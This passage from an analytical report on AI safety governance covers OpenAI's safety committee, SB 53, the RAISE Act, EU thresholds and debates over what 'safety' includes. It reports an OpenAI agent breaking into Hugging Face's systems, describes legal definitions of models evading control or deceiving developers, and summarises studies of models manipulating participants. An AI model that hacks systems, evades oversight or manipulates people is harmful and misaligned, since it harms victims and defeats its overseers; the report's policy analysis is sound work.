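In the other case, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the SSC and two other internal bodies in October 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that their dismissals were a matter for the people who oversee safety, because frightened employees would stop raising concerns and working with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a research organisation OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that the three had broken its rules on handling information. It did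 not link the dismissals to METR or to the attack.

Whichever account is right, it is unclear whether the committee could look into the matter. Hiring and firing are usually management's job, but the committee oversees safety "processes and practices", which seem to include the rules on what safety staff may tell an outside auditor. The committee also has its own interest in those rules, since OpenAI's 2024 announcement promised it regular contact with the safety teams, who can tell it things that managers might not. It could reasonably examine the rules and their effect on staff without deciding whether each dismissal was fair.

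The people who wrote the letter feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict what outside auditors could examine. OpenAI did not end the work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme, begun in November, in which METR and three other organisations assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

### Who can change the remit or overrule the committee

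The nonprofit's board granted the committee its powers and can presumably change them. It must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent. A change of interpretation might not require notice, because the committee's written authority would stay the same if, for example, it stopped treating mental health as a safety issue.

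The approval right should be harder to weaken because it rests on a contract between the nonprofit and the company, but largely the same people run both. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements, reports that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, are members of the SSC, so the committee is more independent than the board above it.

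The *Report Card* also states that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly, but the memorandum's wording is less direct. Under paragraph 13, the company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the company and the nonprofit disagree. The nonprofit's directors can therefore fix a staff shortage on the committee, and they share the blame if they don't.

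The attorneys general can act as outside reviewers. Not For Private Gain argued in a 2025 statement that they could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because the nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to the mission. Under the memorandum, disputes about the agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court. A judge there could decide what "safety and security" covers, presumably after reading the nonpublic documents.

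In November 2026, California sued OpenAI in that court over the Hugging Face attack, but on other grounds. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants and relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. A court can apply those laws without deciding what the SSC's remit covers. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

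The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The memorandum already entitled the state to regular meetings with senior managers and timely information about the company's operations. If the allegation is true, the state did not get what it needed through that entitlement and had to rely on its general law enforcement powers.

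### How Anthropic, Meta and Axon set their limits

Other companies have set up internal overseers with different remits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors. Meta's Oversight Board decides whether posts should stay up on Meta's social networks. It is not an AI safety overseer, but its rules are unusually detailed and public. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, created a board to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technology.

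| Overseer | Who writes the remit | Who interprets it first | Who can amend it | Who can review an interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | The nonprofit's board, within terms agreed with two attorneys general | Managers, when they choose what to bring; the committee, once it takes up a matter | The nonprofit's board, after notice to California; the company must also agree to changes in the contract | The nonprofit's board, or a court if an attorney general sues |
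| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic, in its charter and the trust agreement | The trustees | The trustees together with the board or stockholders, or a large enough majority of stockholders alone | A court, if the company or certain large stockholders sue |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | The board, when it selects cases; Meta, when it answers requests for information | The board, its trustees and Meta jointly, for the charter | No outside body |
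| Axon's ethics board (2018–2022) | Axon | Axon | Axon | No outside body |

Anthropic's trust largely avoids disputes about the meaning of "safety". As the company described it in 2023, the trust has five members with no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. It is easy to tell whether an action falls within a power to elect directors, so the trustees rarely need to interpret their remit. But the trust cannot halt a model itself. It can only elect directors who would, and replace them if they don't, which may be too slow when a release is days away.

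The weak point in the trust's remit is how it can be amended. Most changes need the trustees' agreement, but what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic explained that the arrangement was an experiment and might need correcting. The provisions matter more since Anthropic's public share offering in November 2026, which brought in investors who had no part in designing the trust. How easily stockholders could override the trustees depends on how many votes the new shares carry and what majority the trust's rules now require.

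Meta's Oversight Board began hearing cases in October 2020. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law, but its policy recommendations are advisory. At first users could appeal only Meta's decisions to remove posts. In 2021 they gained the right to appeal decisions to leave posts up, and the board's remit later grew to include Threads. Amending the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the board's members and a majority of the trustees who manage the board's funding, so Meta can block any change but cannot make one alone.

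The company could still limit the board's reach by withholding information. In 2021 the board reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol, and sent Facebook, as the company was then called, 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions were about whether the platform's design had amplified Trump's posts. Facebook said, among other reasons, that the board did not reasonably need the information to decide the case. The board disagreed but could not compel an answer, so Facebook in effect decided that its own design choices were outside the inquiry.

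Meta also writes the content rules that the board applies. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its US fact-checking programme. The board later criticised the company for making the changes hastily, but had no power to block them.

Axon's board had no binding powers, though it had some influence. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. The company later asked the board about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. In 2022, after about a year of discussion, the board voted eight to four against the trial.

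Weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. The plan was much larger than the one the board had rejected, and members had urged the company not to announce it. Nine members, a majority of the board, resigned in protest. The board's formal advice had not stopped the project, but Axon paused it as the resignations became public.

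## Remits fixed by statute

Axon could write, interpret and amend its ethics board's remit without asking anyone. A company can still argue about what a statute means, but only the legislature, or someone it has authorised, can change the words. California, New York and the European Union have laws on the most powerful AI models, and each law's scope depends partly on numerical thresholds. These thresholds help companies tell in advance whether the law applies to them, but they go out of date.

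### What counts as a catastrophic risk in California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. Most of SB 53's duties concern "catastrophic risk". According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk must meet three conditions to count:

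1. The risk is foreseeable and material, and it comes from a developer building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model.
2. The model would contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model does at least one of the following: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, if a person had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evades the control of its developer or user.

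The list of causes can exclude very large harms. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack that destroys $2 billion worth of hospital data. The damage is large enough, but the clause on cyberattacks covers only attacks that a model carries out without human supervision. The definition also requires a "single incident", so it would not cover the deaths of 60 users in separate incidents, even if the same chatbot contributed to all of them.

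No scientific finding shows that 50 is the right casualty threshold. An earlier draft, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, used 100.

The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity and dangerous information that people can already find elsewhere. Under another clause, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A federal agency and an AI company can therefore narrow the state law's reach by contract, without California's consent.

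### Which developers have which duties

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

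Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's penalties apply only to large developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue could ignore its duties without facing a civil penalty.

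A "critical safety incident" is defined more narrowly than readers might expect. It includes loss of control over a model and theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), but only if they cause death or bodily injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

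SB 53's whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk more broadly than the rest of the law does. They include risks from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, regardless of how much computation was used to train them. The law can therefore protect a safety employee who reports a danger that the company has no duty to assess.

### Who can change the definitions

California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It can only recommend changes. Making them requires a bill passed by the Legislature, which the governor can veto.

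The department must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could check. Both considerations favour a numerical threshold over a description. The department does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", so no one has a regular duty to ask whether its casualty figure or list of causes still makes sense. The department also does not have to review the definition of "deploy", which excludes use by a developer's own staff.

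An earlier California bill would have given more of this power to an agency. Under the bill, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, a new Frontier Model Division would have set the computation threshold from 2027. Newly trained models would also have had to cost more than $100 million to train, so the division could not have extended its remit to cheaper ones.

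New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, so she agreed changes with the legislature before signing it in December 2025. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the same threshold as California's, 10²⁶ operations, but the law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

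The amendments brought New York closer to California in other ways. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the law now identifies large developers by California's $500 million revenue test instead of by computation. Maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

New York differs from California more in who can fill in the statute's details. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. Those rules cannot override a number in the statute, but they could define a vague term such as "extensively" when applied to internal use. SB 53 gives no California agency that power.

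The EU AI Act sets its computation threshold ten times lower. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

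The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act. This is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, the institution that enforces these rules also has some control over which models they cover. The Commission cannot use this power to rewrite the rest of the Act.

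### A model between the two lines

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 5 × 10²⁵ operations and offers it in both Europe and California. This amount of computation is five times the European threshold and half the Californian one.

In Europe, the company must notify the Commission. It must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks unless it shows that the model is an exception. In California, SB 53 does not require the company to report on the same model or mention it in its safety framework. If the company has never trained a larger model, it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under SB 53.

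The company then gives the model another 6 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Under SB 53, later training counts toward the original run's total, which is now 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so the model is a frontier model. If the company had intended to reach that total from the start, it would have been a frontier developer from the day training began.

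Under a threshold of this kind, the company's engineers can estimate the computation before they start, the company cannot escape the law by arguing that its model is harmless, and an agency has little room to enlarge its own remit. These advantages depend on the company reporting its computation honestly, since outsiders usually have to estimate it.

As technology improves, the threshold can cover too few models or too many. If developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same capability, one that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10²⁵ in 2027, and a new model with that capability would fall outside SB 53. If computing becomes cheap enough, many companies may train models with more than 10²⁶ operations that are still well behind the best. The revenue test would spare the smaller companies most of the duties, but large companies would still have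 to report on models that nobody considers dangerous.

Europe's arrangement is easier to adjust than California's, because the Commission can move the threshold and can also designate an individual model without moving it. This flexibility leaves a company just below the 10²⁵ threshold with some uncertainty. Companies in California have more certainty, but correcting the number there takes a new law, and the Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks that need further legislation. The earlier Californian bill was a reasonable compromise that would have let an agency update the technical number within a limit only the Legislature could change.

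### When a company can be fined for breaking its own promises

SB 53 specifies which subjects large developers' safety frameworks must address, but leaves the choice of safeguards mostly to the developers. A developer that violates its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It may change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days.

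SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less. Breaking an ambitious promise used to risk only embarrassment, but a developer that commits to stopping work on a dangerous model can now break the law by continuing. It can avoid that legal risk by never making the commitment.

In February, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by not following its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI disputed. In May OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It states that it is the company's framework under SB 53 and that it also serves the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can comply with the AI Act. Nothing public shows that the accusation led to the new document, and the European enforcement coming in August was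 reason enough to write one.

Not For Private Gain called the new framework a "watered-down" version of the old one. Compared with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the new text is narrower in some respects and broader in others.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
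| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, all four kinds of weapon named in SB 53, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Which models | Any that might plausibly reach a danger threshold without adequate safeguards already in place | Those that meet the legal definitions in California or the EU |
| Use inside OpenAI | Includes significant agents that only staff use | "In some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight |
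| Response to the gravest capabilities | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy unless safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| Outside testing | If OpenAI thinks it warranted and testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
| Who decides whether a doubtful model is covered | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Not specified |

Not For Private Gain is right that the new document does not commit OpenAI to halting development. The document says OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies some check, but the only firm consequence of unacceptable risk is that OpenAI will not deploy the model. The coalition's complaint about outside testing is weaker, because the older framework leaves OpenAI nearly as free to decide that no outside test is necessary.

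OpenAI's treatment of internal use may not comply with SB 53. The law requires the framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's document appears to cover internal use only for that one risk. But an employee could use an unreleased model to design a biological weapon without the model circumventing oversight. California could argue that OpenAI has published less than the law requires, though OpenAI could point to passages that mention risks from development and use more generally.

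In other respects the new framework covers more. A model that could help someone kill 200 people may fall short of the older document's definition of severe harm, but it easily meets the new one's. The new framework also includes manipulation again, after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, although the company describes its work on that risk as exploratory and has no firm thresholds for it.

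The new Frontier Governance Framework also gives OpenAI less control over which models are covered. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, makes the "final determination" in doubtful cases. The new framework takes its definitions of covered models from California and EU law, so a court could overrule OpenAI's reading of them.

OpenAI does not accept that it has lowered its standards. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. A sensible reason for the split is that the Preparedness Framework is partly a research document, and a company may be more willing to publish untested ideas if a prosecutor can't treat each one as a binding promise. Anthropic had also published a separate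 compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

OpenAI's conduct since then gives its account some support. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards during development. The Frontier Governance Framework would not have required a pause in development.

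But the same events show how much freedom a voluntary document leaves. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to halting development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and promises an update before any model reaches that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical without making the update. OpenAI did list the protections it was using, but it chose them under pressure and judged for itself whether they were enough.

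The Preparedness Framework still has some legal force, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If OpenAI told the public it was following the framework when it knew it wasn't, California could sue over the statement. That case would be harder to win than one over a broken commitment, because the state would have to show that OpenAI misled people.

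### Removal from above

A higher legislature can take away a remit that a lower one has granted. In the United States, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. SB 53 also overrides rules that California cities and counties adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

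SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it still violates California law, and the office must withdraw its acceptance if the federal rule becomes too weak. Under preemption, Congress would instead decide whether a federal substitute was good enough, or whether to have one at all.

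In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the bill would also write existing federal programmes into law. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

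The draft's effect on SB 53 would also depend on the meaning of "development". GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the preempted laws as those related to AI "development", but SB 53 also covers storage, use and deployment. Its provisions are severable, so a court might strike out the duties that apply while a company builds a model and keep the duty to publish a report when the company releases it. Developers would argue that the two are inseparable, because the report summarises risk assessments made during development.

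OpenAI published its own proposal, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), in the same week. It calls for a national framework that builds on what the state laws have in common, with a stronger role for the federal government's AI testing institute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes this as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, into federal law.

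A national version of these duties would apply in every state and spare companies from tracking small differences between state laws. It would also suit OpenAI, which has already written its compliance document for California. Whether preemption reduces safety oversight depends mainly on what replaces the state laws. Congress could enact equivalent duties and give a federal body the means to enforce them, which would move the remit to a new overseer. If it preempted the state laws without doing so, there would be a gap in oversight of at least three years.

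Neither proposal had become law by the time Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. If a draft has not passed when the new Congress begins in January, its old sponsors or new ones will have to start over. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects members to want heavy regulation but notes that a bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Londono sees this as a chance for a modest compromise.

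A compromise could include preemption, since companies want it and Democrats could demand federal safety duties in return. A deadlock would favour the states, because their laws stay in force unless Congress acts or a court strikes them down. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, days before the new Congress convenes.

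## Whether a risk counts as "safety"

California's legislature chose to limit SB 53 mostly to catastrophic risks. Many people who work on AI think an overseer of AI safety should cover much more. On the narrow view, safety means preventing severe, large-scale harm from highly capable models, such as when a model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon. On the broad view, it means preventing any serious harm that AI does to people, such as when a hiring tool unfairly rejects an applicant.

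People who disagree about whether a risk counts as "safety" often confuse whether the risk matters with whether a particular overseer should handle it. A fire inspector who finds spoiled meat in a restaurant kitchen can consider it dangerous and still leave it to the food inspector, though that is a good decision only if there is a food inspector who can get into the kitchen.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad definition, under which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This still excludes some ethical questions about AI, such as who may legitimately hold power over others. But the definition is for a field of research, which can be broad without much trouble because each researcher chooses a topic. An overseer has one budget and may have the power to impose fines, so it needs further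 reasons for a broad remit.

### The case for a narrow remit

Supporters of a narrow remit can argue as follows:

1. A few AI risks could kill thousands of people or do damage that nobody can undo.
2. An overseer that also has to deal with smaller harms will neglect these risks.
3. Assessing them takes rare technical skills that are less useful for other harms.
4. Other regulators can deal with the other harms.
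5. Other harms are more politically divisive, and a fight over them could cost the overseer the support it needs.

They conclude that an AI safety overseer should cover only the most severe risks.

OpenAI makes the argument from severity in its Preparedness Framework, explaining that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. But small harms add up. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and each year contributes to the death of one in every 100,000 of them. That is 5,000 deaths a year. A 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people averages 1,000 deaths a year. On these invented figures the chatbot is the greater danger, but a remit limited to large single incidents would exclude it.

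A supporter of the narrow view could reply that society can notice 5,000 deaths and make the company change its chatbot, whereas some catastrophes leave no chance to correct the mistake. This is better than an argument from size alone, but it depends on someone counting the deaths and having the power to act on them.

The argument about focus is partly that everyday harms put pressure on an overseer through complaints and news stories, while a catastrophe that hasn't happened does not. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that a broad definition does not require equal attention to everything. Work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority, but would still come first if it prevented more harm. They suspect that it would not, so their answer may not reassure people who are more worried about catastrophes. The answer also assumes that the overseer can set its own priorities. A regulator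 that must by law answer every complaint can't do that, so it has more reason to want a narrow remit than an institute that chooses its own research.

Different risks require different experts. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes biologists, while finding out whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier takes psychologists and months of data. But even a narrow remit usually includes biology, hacking and the automation of AI research, which have so little in common that the overseer already has to hire from separate fields. It could use the same access to models, and some of the same testing methods, for other risks.

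Other regulators already cover many everyday harms. Agencies that enforce discrimination, consumer and privacy law existed long before chatbots, and they know their subjects well. But many of them mainly deal with the businesses that use AI, and may have no way to examine a developer's model. If coverage by another body were enough to exclude a risk, AI overseers would also have to leave out bioterrorism and hacking, which police forces, health agencies and cybersecurity centres already deal with. Yet supporters of a narrow remit want AI overseers to cover both. The important question is whether another body can see what happens inside the developer.

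The worry about political disputes has some basis. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, objected to treating existential risk and the diversity of AI-generated pictures as the same subject. An overseer that took on both could lose the support of people who care only about existential risk.

A narrow remit has political drawbacks too. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, warn that people who doubt predictions of existential risk may resist safety measures if they think those predictions are the only reason for the measures. The public may also come to believe that AI safety has nothing to do with the systems they use. An overseer therefore can't avoid politics by covering fewer risks, although it may be able to choose which disputes it enters.

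### The case for a broad remit

The main argument for a broad remit has three premises:

1. AI already harms people, while its catastrophic risks are predictions.
2. Small and large harms often have the same causes, so an overseer can learn about one by studying the other.
3. The risks that a narrow remit leaves out often have no other overseer.

US Vice President Kamala Harris took the broad view in a November 2023 speech that coincided with Britain's AI safety summit. She called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities (quoted in Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*). Present harms clearly deserve attention because they already have victims. Catastrophic risks are overseen in order to act before there are victims, so an overseer cannot wait for the same certainty. The contrast between real and predicted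 risks is also weaker than it was in 2023. An AI agent breaking into another company's systems used to be a standard example of a speculative danger, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Different risks can share a cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both appear in their training text. An overseer that examined how a company filters its training data would learn about both risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that researchers can test ideas more easily on existing systems than on future ones, so work on present harms may produce more reliable knowledge.

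Two harms with the same cause may call for different decisions. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't explain how to build a bomb, but people disagree about which remarks count as hate speech, and a body of engineers has no special authority to settle that. One overseer could reasonably inspect the filtering while another decides what the company must filter out.

Shared causes can also lie outside the model. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argue that a purely technical agenda is inadequate and call for a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying AI's risks together with the wider social systems AI is part of. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument even for severe risks, because tests of the model alone would not have revealed that OpenAI's incident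 responders would misjudge the early warning signs. But this is a reason for an overseer to use broader methods, which a body with a short list of risks could also adopt.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh studied how broad the field already is. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed about 2,800 results to 383 papers on making AI safe. They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about "noise and outliers", or how systems cope with messy and unusual data. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, and included the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition of making aircraft, medicines and software safe.

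The review shows that plenty of safety research has nothing to do with human extinction, but it can't reliably show what share. The search looked for "robust" and "align" as well as "safe", which favours technical work on reliability. It also ended on 1 November 2023 and left out most preprints and online forums, where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Most of the variety they found is also technical. A paper on how a program classifies blurred photographs, for example, is about neither catastrophes nor social harms such as discrimination and loneliness. The review therefore gives more support to including ordinary engineering failures in an overseer's remit than to including social harms.

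The strongest reason for a broad remit is probably that nobody else may be able to examine a harmful product, and refusing to examine it doesn't help its victims. However, legislators could create a more suitable body, and they may feel less need to do so if an AI safety overseer has nominally accepted the job. Since a new body can take years to set up, temporarily extending an existing remit may still be worthwhile if the overseer gets the staff to carry it out.

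### Who gains from drawing the line

The meaning of "safety" affects who receives money and authority. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) examined a similar contest over what counts as science. Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for scientists' efforts to separate science from other intellectual activities, and argued that these efforts help them gain authority and career opportunities, deny these to "pseudoscientists", and protect their research from political interference.

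People who define AI safety can have similar motives. Researchers are more likely to receive grants and advise governments if their subject counts as safety. A government institute can avoid political trouble by leaving out a divisive subject, as Britain's did when it excluded bias. Companies have an interest too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn of "safety-washing", in which developers talk about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. Solana makes the opposite accusation in Semafor, that the broad definition benefits diversity campaigners who are good at navigating bureaucracies.

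Neither accusation shows that the boundary is in the wrong place. A biologist who wants more money for biosecurity may be right that biosecurity needs it. But when someone with a stake in the outcome moves a risk out of an overseer's remit, it is worth checking whether another body takes it on. If one does, and has similar access and powers, the move may be a sensible division of labour. If none does, the move has the same practical effect as deciding that the risk doesn't matter.

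### Manipulation

OpenAI and Google have made opposite decisions about manipulation. In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It still listed persuasion in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025), but removed it from the framework that April. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the measures that would apply instead: restrictions on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

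Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a medium risk, so a high rating for persuasion could have stopped a release. The revised framework no longer rates persuasion, which removes that possible barrier and takes persuasion out of a process that the SSC oversees. The committee could still take up manipulation separately.

Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm as easily with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but does not say which ones it fails. It adds that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole.

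Severity and speed are probably the hardest of OpenAI's criteria for persuasion to meet. The harm from a distorted election is hard to measure in deaths or dollars, and propaganda usually works gradually. But gradual harm can still be impossible to remedy, since a country can't easily rerun an election after discovering that a campaign deceived its voters. The criteria allow for such harm, so persuasion's slowness alone doesn't rule it out.

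Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a warning level for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labels this level exploratory. Google accepts that manipulation causes harm more slowly than some other risks and that society has defences against it. It treats these as reasons not to require the most costly security for such models, whereas OpenAI left the risk out of its framework.

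Both companies take the narrow view and limit their frameworks to severe risks, but they disagree about manipulation. Each has to decide whether harm that is large, slow and hard to count is "severe". A supporter of the broad view can easily call manipulation a safety risk, but still has to decide who should test for it.

Google has shown that researchers can measure some forms of manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers recorded each participant's attitudes, then randomly assigned participants to material without AI, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, or a model without such instructions. Afterwards they measured changes in attitudes and behaviour, for example in a simulated investment or a choice of dietary supplements.

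The model used the most manipulative tactics when the researchers explicitly told it to. It was least effective on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another, so an overseer would need to test several subjects. A model that fails to sell people a useless supplement might still talk them into a bad investment. King notes that behaviour in these experiments may not predict behaviour elsewhere. The studies weaken the argument that nobody can measure manipulation, but they don't show how much of it would amount to severe harm.

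Other developers now test for manipulation too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes it among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also covers it, in line with a European code that requires companies to consider it. OpenAI argues there that monitoring after release is often a better response than testing beforehand. This makes sense for influence campaigns, where the evidence may be a pattern across many accounts, but such monitoring cannot help the company decide whether to release the model.

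A company's list of risks is also an unreliable guide to how its models behave. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on harmful topics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved and Google's had got worse, even though Google had added manipulation to its framework and OpenAI had dropped it. This does not show that Google broke a commitment, because the test measured willingness and Google's warning level concerns ability.

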